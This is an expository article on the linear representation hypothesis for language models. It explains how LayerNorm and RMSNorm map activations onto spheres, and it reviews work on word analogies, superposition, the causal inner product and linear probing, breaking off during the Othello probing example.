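# The linear representation hypothesis and whether normalisation onto a hypersphere explains it

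## Activations, directions and normalisation layers

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a statement, as directions in the space of their internal activations. The hypothesis mainly concerns language models, and a good deal of research on understanding and controlling them relies on some version of it. Researchers train simple classifiers (linear probes) to read concepts out of activations, and they add fixed vectors (steering vectors) to activations to change what a model writes.

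Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rescale activations to a standard length at certain steps. Vectors of the same length lie on a sphere centred at the origin, so they can differ only in direction. Some people conclude that this rescaling is why concepts are represented as directions. Whether they are right depends on what the model rescales and at which point in the computation.

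### Vectors, lengths and angles

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of d numbers, called an activation. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, d is 1,600, and in Meta's Llama 3 8B it is 4,096. An activation is a vector h = (h₁, …, h_d), which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space.

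The length, or norm, of the arrow is

||h|| = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²).

The direction of a vector h is h/||h||, the vector divided by its length, which has length 1. For the vector (7, 1, −5), the length is √75, about 8.66, and the direction is roughly (0.81, 0.12, −0.58).

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d. It also equals ||a|| ||b|| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives cos θ, which is called the cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If h becomes ten times longer, its dot product with any given vector is also multiplied by ten but the cosine stays the same, and much of the dispute about normalisation is about this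 difference.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal, so cosines need careful interpretation. With d = 4,096, the typical cosine between random directions is about 1/√d, or 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.1, which would be negligible in three dimensions, is then about six times the typical chance value.

### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that has become common in interpretability research. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This is the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer then has two components, attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. A component reads from the stream by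 multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it only by adding its result. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all components so far.

After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each possible next token. The dot product of a token's row with the final activation is that token's score, or logit. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities.

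Elhage and colleagues stress how linear this arrangement is. The components have nonlinear steps inside them, but they read from and write to the stream linearly, and the stream only accumulates what they write. In this picture, no coordinate of the stream is special, because rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it to match would give the same model. That is a reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in single coordinates. The picture is idealised because it leaves out layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues treat in an appendix.

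### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make networks train faster. In a transformer it takes one activation, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that activation's own d coordinates, and returns

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ (hᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ,

where μ = (h₁ + … + h_d)/d and σ² is the average of (hᵢ − μ)² over the coordinates. The gain g and the bias b each have one entry per coordinate. They usually start at 1 and 0, and training adjusts them.

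Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little. They dropped it, and divided by the root mean square of the coordinates:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

Across several tasks and architectures, RMSNorm worked about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent. It has since become the usual choice in large language models.

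With gain 1 and bias 0, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 1, from the earlier example h = (7, 1, −5) to get (6, 0, −6). It then divides by the standard deviation, √(72/3) or about 4.90, which gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). RMSNorm divides h by its root mean square, √(75/3) = 5, which gives (1.4, 0.2, −1). Both outputs have length √3, about 1.73. RMSNorm keeps the direction of h exactly, while LayerNorm turns it by about 11.5 degrees because it removes the part of h along (1, 1, 1).

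Multiplying h by 10 gives (70, 10, −50) and changes neither output. Adding 3 to every coordinate of h gives (10, 4, −2). LayerNorm still returns (1.22, 0, −1.22) for this vector, but RMSNorm now returns (1.58, 0.63, −0.32). So both operations discard length, and LayerNorm also discards any constant added to all coordinates.

### Sphere or ellipsoid

For an activation h in d dimensions, RMS(h) = ||h||/√d, so RMSNorm without gain maps h to √d · h/||h||. It preserves the direction of every nonzero activation and rescales it to lie on the sphere of radius √d around the origin. For Llama 3 8B, that radius is 64.

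LayerNorm without gain and bias subtracts the mean from h and then, like RMSNorm, rescales the result to length √d. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) show that subtracting the mean removes the component of h along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). The outputs therefore lie on the part of the sphere that is orthogonal to this vector. In three dimensions, RMSNorm outputs fill an ordinary sphere, while LayerNorm outputs fill only a circle on it.

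LayerNorm's extra step seems to matter little in practice. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between each activation and the all-ones vector before normalisation. In every model except GPT-2 XL, including both that use RMSNorm, the average angle was about 90 degrees with a small spread, so the extra step would remove almost nothing. For most purposes, then, one can treat LayerNorm and RMSNorm as the same operation.

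Implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant ε, by default 0.00001 in PyTorch, to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid division by zero. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, points out that outputs therefore land just inside the surface of the sphere. For an activation whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, the shortfall is about five parts in a million. It becomes noticeable only when the coordinates hardly vary. At a standard deviation near 0.003, for example, the output reaches about 70 per cent of the full radius.

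The gain is a more serious problem because it can stretch each coordinate by a different factor, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for both kinds of layer, when no gain is zero, the outputs stay on a sphere if and only if all the gains have the same absolute value. For RMSNorm, the ellipsoid has semi-axes of length √d·|gᵢ|. The gains normally start out equal, so an untrained model's outputs do lie on a sphere, but training generally distorts it. *Traveling Words* (2023) notes that a bias, if the layer has one, also moves the centre away from the origin.

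RMSNorm's outputs can differ in length when its gains are unequal. For example, if the first coordinate has a gain of 2 and the others have a gain of 1, RMSNorm sends (7, 1, −5) to (2.8, 0.2, −1), which has length 2.98. It sends the equally long (−5, 1, 7) to (−2, 0.2, 1.4), which has length 2.45. The gain also changes the directions of activations, and so the cosines between them.

In an earlier version of the same paper, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that gain and bias in trained models changed the lengths of the normalised vectors only marginally, so the vectors stayed near a sphere. However, normalisation also changed the directions of activations, rotating them by a non-trivial angle. In Llama 3, the gain must cause this rotation, because the model uses RMSNorm, which cannot rotate a vector without its gain.

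The gain's distortion of the sphere matters little for what a model can compute, because the gain is a fixed linear operation and the next component begins by multiplying by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues observe that the gain can be folded into that matrix, and the mean subtraction and bias into the weights as well, without changing the model. The division by σ or RMS(h) cannot be folded in, because that number differs from one activation to the next. We can therefore always describe a component as reading from an exact sphere with altered weights, but anyone who measures cosines has to say whether they measured them before or after the gain.

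### Where the normalisation sits

The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, which is known as post-norm. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that this makes the gradients near the output large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to begin very low and rise slowly, a schedule called warm-up. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. They moved the normalisation to the input of each component, an existing variant known as pre-norm, and normalised once more before the unembedding. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard.

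Several recent models normalise both the input and the output of each component. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave this third arrangement its name. The three compare as follows, where x is the stream and F is a component.

| Placement | New value of the stream | What F reads | Length of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(x + F(x)) | the stream, already normalised | roughly constant |
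| Pre-norm | x + F(Norm(x)) | a normalised copy | free, tends to grow with depth |
| Peri-norm | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | a normalised copy | free, but each step adds a limited amount |

In a pre-norm model, each component receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the model adds the component's output to the unnormalised original. The common statement that a transformer's activations lie on a sphere is therefore true of the components' inputs, up to the gain and bias, but false of the residual stream in most current models.

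The stream's length varies a great deal. Gupta and colleagues found that it grew from layer to layer in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, with a wide spread between tokens, while the length of the normalised copies stayed close to √d. Kim and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training and found that the variance of the activations grew exponentially with depth under pre-norm but stayed roughly constant under post-norm.

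A few tokens account for much of the spread in activation size. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports measurements from models that gain layers during training. In the pre-norm version, the root mean square of the residual stream at ordinary tokens rose from 7.1 to 11.5 as the model deepened. At document-boundary tokens it rose from 119 to 425, ending about 37 times as high as at ordinary tokens. In the post-norm version, it stayed below 2.5 at both kinds of token.

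OLMo 2, an open model family, does not fit neatly into the table. Kim and colleagues count it as peri-norm, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes it as replacing input normalisation with normalisation after the component and of two intermediate quantities inside attention. If the second description is right, OLMo 2's components read the stream at its actual length, and the claims about reading in the rest of this section would need further argument to apply to it.

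### Scale invariance

A function f is scale invariant if f(ch) = f(h) for every positive number c. Both normalisation layers are scale invariant if we ignore ε, because multiplying h by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c. A component F that reads its input through a normalisation layer is therefore scale invariant too, because F(Norm(ch)) = F(Norm(h)). *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* calls this "layernorm blindness". Attention reads the activations of many tokens, but the model normalises each token separately, so rescaling each token's activation by a different positive factor does not change attention's output.

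The scaling factor c must be positive. With c = −1, RMSNorm returns the opposite point on its sphere (or ellipsoid), which a component can treat quite differently.

Scale invariance does not extend to the network as a whole. A pre-norm step turns h into h + F(Norm(h)). If the stream is c times longer, the step gives ch + F(Norm(h)), which adds the same vector to a longer one. Suppose the stream is (7, 1, −5) and a component writes (0, 5, 1), which is orthogonal to it. The sum is (7, 6, −4), so the stream turns by about 30 degrees. If the stream were (70, 10, −50), the component would write the same vector, but the stream would turn by only about 3 degrees. The next component reads only the direction, so its input differs between the two cases.

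The length of the residual stream vector therefore doesn't affect what a component reads, but the longer the vector is, the less the component's output can change the direction that later components read. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes this point about pre-norm models in general, and adds that a layer can produce a sizeable update that has little effect because the stream is already long.

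The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps its residual stream from growing by dividing it by the square root of the number of components that have written to it so far. RMSNorm ignores this scaling, so the next component's input is unchanged, but that component's output is added to a shorter vector and so has a larger relative effect.

The output of a pre-norm model is invariant to the scale of the activation only after the last component has added its output. At that point only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so multiplying the activation by any positive number leaves every logit unchanged. Multiplying an earlier activation will generally change the model's predictions.

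## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The idea that concepts are directions is older than the transformer and grew out of work on word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" therefore gives a point close to "queen".

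### Word analogies

Researchers turned this observation into a test. For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they compute c − a + b and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result, excluding a, b and c. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracies for GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings from 2014, of 75 per cent on an early test and less than 30 per cent on a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

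Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced the BATS analogy test and ran the same trained GloVe model on it and the older Google test. The model scored 80.4 per cent on the Google test and 28.5 per cent on BATS. The choice of relations probably explains much of the gap. In the Google test, 57 per cent of the questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. BATS covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, spread evenly over grammatical endings, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy, and general knowledge.

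Accuracy varied widely between relations. A second model, which Gladkova and colleagues built from word co-occurrence counts, scored 77 per cent on capitals and 71 per cent on regular plurals, but 3 per cent on parts and wholes (car and engine) and zero on animals and their shelters (fox and den). A typical mistake was to return another form of an input word, such as "potatoes" instead of "brown" for "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether the embeddings lack the relations that scored poorly or contain them in a form that adding an offset cannot retrieve.

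So even in the setting that made the idea famous, constant offsets held for some relations and failed for many others. (Why they arise at all is a separate matter, on which there are several theories.)

### The 2022 statement

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common only recently. Lee and colleagues found five papers using it by the end of 2022, some of them on unrelated topics in psychology, and 612 by December 2025. They trace the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. "Feature" here means roughly what this account calls a concept.

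Their definition is more specific than the slogan. Each concept i has a fixed vector Wᵢ, and a number xᵢ gives how strongly the concept is present. The activation is then the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. The strength xᵢ can depend on the text in a complicated way, as it surely does for sarcasm. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the concepts to be.

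In this formula, each concept's direction is the direction of its vector Wᵢ. An activation that expresses twenty concepts is a sum of twenty such vectors, so its direction combines theirs. Normalisation discards the activation's length, but this does not imply that the activation is a sum of concept vectors or that any concept has a fixed vector.

### Some concepts or all of them

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, networks use directions to represent "some or many" of their features. In the strong version, they represent all features, or the vast majority, this way. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Researchers have found many concept directions, but these findings don't show how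 much of a network's computation such directions account for.

Smith's main reason for doubt is that a network can encode knowledge without having a vector for it. For example, a chess program might move its knights correctly because many small heuristics together produce legal moves, although no part of its activations represents the rule for knights. Even an exhaustive search for directions would then miss the rule. Some AI safety proposals involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, but a list of directions would be complete only if the strong version were true.

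Lee and colleagues restate the strong version as a claim about all features, without Smith's allowance for exceptions. A single counterexample would therefore refute their version, while a handful would not refute Smith's. They consider the circular arrangement of the days of the week in some models to be a counterexample.

### Four claims under one name

Whichever version they have in mind, researchers use the name for at least four claims about how a concept relates to an activation h.

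| Claim | Content | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Changing the concept, and nothing else, changes h by about the same vector v each time | Word analogies, differences between paired prompts |
| Linear readability | Some fixed w and b give the concept's value as w·h + b | Linear probes |
| Linear control | Adding a fixed vector v to h changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone | Steering vectors |
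| Sparse sum | h is a sum of concept vectors, of which only a few are active at once | Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into such sums |

One of these claims can hold for a concept while another fails. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point about readability, noting that a linear classifier may separate two classes perfectly even though no consistent direction leads from one to the other. Suppose two English sentences have activations (0, 0) and (0, 2), and their French translations have activations (1, 3) and (1, −4). The first coordinate is 0 for English and 1 for French, so a probe can read the language without error. But the offsets from English to French are (1, 3) and (1, −6), which are 152 degrees apart.

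A constant offset does not guarantee readability either. If activations had a single coordinate, with English sentences at 0, 1 and 2 and their translations at 1, 2 and 3, the offset would always be 1, yet no threshold would separate the languages.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that an offset and a probe are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. They change differently when the same activations are described in new coordinates. Suppose the offset and the probe for a concept are both (1, 1), and we then double the first coordinate of every activation. The offset becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activations. The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two vectors are now about 37 degrees apart, although the information in the activations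 has not changed.

In general, if the new activations are Ah for some invertible matrix A, an offset v becomes Av and a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into offsets works consistently under every such change, except the useless rule that sends every probe to zero. The conversion requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Researchers who compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, or who steer with a probe's weights, have chosen one, usually without stating it.

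Length raises a similar problem. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. The experimenters added a vector to activations, and the effect of this depends on the vector's length. They also removed each activation's component along the same vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, and the experimenters reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, but the two results support somewhat different claims.

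RMSNorm rescales each residual stream activation according to its Euclidean length. Stretching the stream along one coordinate would change the divisor by a different factor for each activation, so no fixed change to the later weights could compensate. A rotation preserves length, so the later weights can compensate for it. Normalisation therefore rules out many of the coordinate changes that Yao and colleagues consider, but it doesn't show whether the model arranges its concepts according to Euclidean geometry.

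### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the best-known attempt to connect offsets, probes and steering. It defines a concept through counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender.

Their theory concerns the very end of the model, where a word's logit is h·u. Here h is the final activation after normalisation, and u is the word's row of the unembedding. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so for any two words

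log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king).

Suppose the differences u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and so on are all positive multiples of one vector g. Then the log odds for each pair are h·g times a positive number that depends on the pair. So if the concept has a constant direction in the unembedding, that direction is a linear probe for it.

Steering requires a vector that can be added to activations. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that differ in the probability of the target concept but not of any concept causally separable from it. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. If the activations of the two contexts in each pair always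 differ by a positive multiple of one vector s, then adding s to an activation raises the probability of the target concept and leaves all causally separable concepts unchanged.

The probe g and the steering vector s need not point the same way, for the reason Yao and colleagues give. Training does not determine which geometry would relate them, because transforming all the final activations by an invertible matrix and the unembedding by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose a geometry in which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product, and they prove that, given enough separable concepts, it converts each g into the corresponding s.

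To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about a causally separable one. This leaves d free parameters, for which they make the simplest choice, giving

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. The effect is the same as first stretching the space until the rows vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening, and then taking ordinary dot products.

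They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each counterfactual pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the held-out pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, on which the word embeddings had also done badly.

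Directions from the unembedding also worked as probes and as steering vectors. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male–female direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector made "Queen" the most likely, and a larger multiple pushed "king" out of the top five.

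The theory covers only concepts that a single output token can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness in this way, and that even "king" and "queen" differ in more than one respect, since they are also playing cards. The theorems also apply only to the last activation, but most probing and steering research concerns earlier layers.

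### Orthogonality among random concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues extended the approach to hierarchies and to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as being an animal. In their theory, the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They reported that this held in Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet.

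Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the analysis on concepts that should not behave this way. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They found a similar result for nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and even when they replaced the trained unembedding with random numbers.

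They attribute this to whitening, which pushes the vectors of all tokens towards orthogonality. For a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, whitening can make the vectors exactly orthogonal. Suppose we then invent one category that contains a, b and c, and another that contains d, e and f. The contrast between the categories is a + b + c − d − e − f, and the contrast between two members of the first is a − b. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the made-up hierarchy has the predicted geometry. A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their vectors exactly orthogonal, but in thousands of dimensions most vectors are already nearly orthogonal.

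This is a serious objection to treating orthogonality as evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy of concepts. It is a much weaker objection to the original experiments on counterfactual pairs, because Park and colleagues compared real pairs with random ones and found a clear difference. They also found that related concepts, such as different verb endings, were noticeably non-orthogonal to each other, which would be unexpected for random vectors.

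In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) later tested whether the causal inner product is useful by trying to transfer concept vectors between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened the space for each language, found the rotation that best matched the two spaces, and measured how close the transferred vector came to the target language's own vector for the concept. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same amounts of stretching in random directions.

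The real geometry beat a plain rotation without whitening in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and the randomised geometry did so in 51.0 per cent, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). So the particular directions the causal inner product singles out did not help. This is evidence against one application of the geometry, but it doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal. The method could also have failed because the languages don't share a geometry.

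Acharya and colleagues also found that concept vectors taken from activations lie mostly in directions where the unembedding rows vary little, while differences between the rows lie mostly in directions where they vary a lot. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' formula, s = Cov(u)⁻¹g, because multiplying by Cov(u)⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance components of g and enlarges the others. So a concept's direction in the unembedding can be quite different from its direction in the activations.

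### Superposition

The near-orthogonality that weakens the evidence for the causal geometry also lets a linear representation hold many concepts. A model with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions, but it can have far more that are nearly orthogonal, because random directions in that many dimensions typically have cosines of only about 1/64 in magnitude.

A standard bound, which also appears in the work by Garg and colleagues discussed below, shows how many directions fit. For random vectors with entries ±1/√d, the probability that two of them have a cosine above μ in magnitude is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). With d = 4,096, this guarantees at least 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines are all at most 0.1 in magnitude. If we allow cosines up to 0.2, the number rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

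Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then interfere with each other, so when one is active, a probe for another gives a small false reading. Suppose k other concepts are active at strength 1, in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The typical error in reading one concept is then √k/64. For 16 active concepts this is about 0.06, which is easy to tolerate. For 400 it is 0.31, and for 4,096 it is 1, as large as the signal itself. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them apply to any given piece of text.

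Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. One network had to compress 20 artificial concepts into 5 numbers and then recover them. When all the concepts were usually active, it stored only the five most important. As the concepts became active less often, it stored more of them, at first by placing two concepts in opposite directions along one line. A purely linear version of the network never stored more than five. The nonlinear version ended with a step that sets negative values to zero, which can filter out small interference when the bias is suitable. They said it is unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

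### Storing a concept and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a sum of concept vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each concept's strength from that sum to within some error ε. It shows that the first does not guarantee the second. This contradicts the reasoning of Elhage and colleagues in *Toy Models* that if a layer represents a concept linearly, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step.

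The difference affects how many dimensions a model needs. Suppose there are m possible concepts, of which at most k are active at once. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a classical result from signal processing implies that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. For linear probes and a fixed ε, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

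The k² comes from interference between concepts. If all the cosines between concept vectors are below ε/k, then k active concepts can change a reading by at most k · ε/k = ε. Fitting m vectors with cosines that small takes about log m/(ε/k)² dimensions, which is k² log m/ε². It is harder to prove that many fewer dimensions wouldn't be enough, because the probes can differ from the concept vectors.

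Both requirements grow only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can store and read out a number of concepts exponential in its number of dimensions. If ten times as many concepts are active at once, the layer needs roughly ten times as many dimensions with an unrestricted decoder, but roughly a hundred times as many with linear probes. Giving the probe a bias and an activation function, as a real neuron has, does not change the hundredfold increase much.

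Garg and colleagues also show that the angles between concept vectors can be misleading. In one example, the vector for concept i is cᵢ + 3p and its probe is cᵢ + 3q, where p, q and the many cᵢ are unit vectors, all nearly orthogonal to one another. Any two concept vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3p, while each concept vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe. The probes still work, because the dot product of a probe with its own concept vector is about 1 and with any other concept vector about 0.

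Accurate reading therefore requires each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' vectors, but the concept vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. The example depends on long vectors. If all concept vectors and probes have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe has to match its concept vector, and different concepts' vectors have to be nearly orthogonal. A normalisation layer does not impose this length condition, because it fixes the length of the whole activation, not the lengths of the concept vectors or probes.

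### A version that evidence can refute

Because the name covers so many claims, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version, which most papers rely on, is nearly impossible to refute. It claims only that some concepts are represented linearly, so its defenders can always reply that a counterexample involves a concept that isn't one of them. Supporting evidence is also limited to the cases tested. One study of gender might compare "king" with "queen", and another might look at how a model continues a sentence about a nurse. Finding a linear representation in one case implies little about the other.

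Their remedy is to make each claim about a specific model, location in it, concept and dataset. The researcher also chooses a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the concept at that location if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that the average error of Wh + b, over the dataset's distribution, is at most ε. For example, one could claim that a linear probe on layer 15 of a certain model can tell French from Spanish in Wikipedia passages with at most 5 per cent errors. If the best linear probe makes 20 per cent errors on unseen passages, the claim is false, and nobody can rescue it by redefining the concept.

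Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from the representation's use. A concept may be readable from an activation even if nothing later in the model depends on it, so probes provide evidence only about formation. To show use, a researcher has to intervene by changing the representation and observe the corresponding change in the output.

The theorems of Park and colleagues apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that, in experiments, linear structure is usually clearest and steering usually most effective in the middle layers. The theorems therefore don't support papers that cite them to justify linear methods in the middle layers.

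The definition is broader than the idea of one direction per concept because W can have several rows. A model that arranged the days of the week in a circle would pass the formation test, since a linear classifier can separate seven points on a circle, yet the survey lists that arrangement as a counterexample to the hypothesis. The definition would need an added requirement to limit each concept to a single direction.

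In a pre-norm transformer, we also have to specify whether the probe reads the residual stream before or after normalisation. Ignoring the learned gain, RMSNorm divides the activation h by a positive number, which keeps the sign of w·h, so a yes-or-no probe without a bias gives the same answer in both places. With a bias, or with a graded quantity such as a date, the answers can differ because the divisor varies between activations. In these cases, a concept can be linearly readable only before normalisation or only after it.

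## Evidence from probing

Much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from linear probes. They test linear readability, the claim that some fixed vector w recovers a concept from an activation. Researchers have built accurate probes for grammar, sentiment, geography, truth and many other concepts. The conclusions one can draw from a probe's high accuracy depend on the comparisons reported with it.

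### Training and testing a probe

To build a truth probe, for example, a researcher labels a set of statements true or false, runs each one through the language model, and saves the activation at one layer and one token. This is usually the last token, because attention can bring information there from the whole sentence. The researcher then fits the probe to most of the saved activations, without changing the language model, and keeps the rest, often a fifth or a tenth, as a test set.

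Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common form of probe, logistic regression:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here μ is the average training activation, and σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting adjusts the d entries of w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting w is the candidate concept direction. The researcher then measures how well the probe does on the test set, and often repeats the process at each layer.

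A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. For a graded quantity such as latitude, researchers use linear regression and report R², the share of the quantity's variation that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

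### How accuracy can mislead

A linear classifier with a bias can separate any d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions, whatever their labels. In a plane, a straight line can split any three points that are not collinear, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. With d = 4,096, a linear classifier can always separate 4,097 such points, and it has a 50% chance of separating 8,194 with random labels. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, so a probe could fit all of them perfectly even if the labels were random, and only accuracy on held-out data is informative.

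A probe can do well on held-out sentences by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they set a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can solve this task only by memorising the labels, but memorisation also works on new sentences because most of their words occur in the training sentences.

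A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the network's was 4.5, so the network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe's control score shows that they also memorise a good deal.

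Another useful baseline is a network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, cites several studies in which probes extracted substantial information from such networks. This is possible because random weights transform the input without destroying the information in it. A probe's accuracy on a trained model is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

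### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known probing dispute concerns a small transformer that plays the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million random legal games. The model received only a list of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

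Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 tiles was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20 to 23 per cent, only slightly better than the 27 to 29 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

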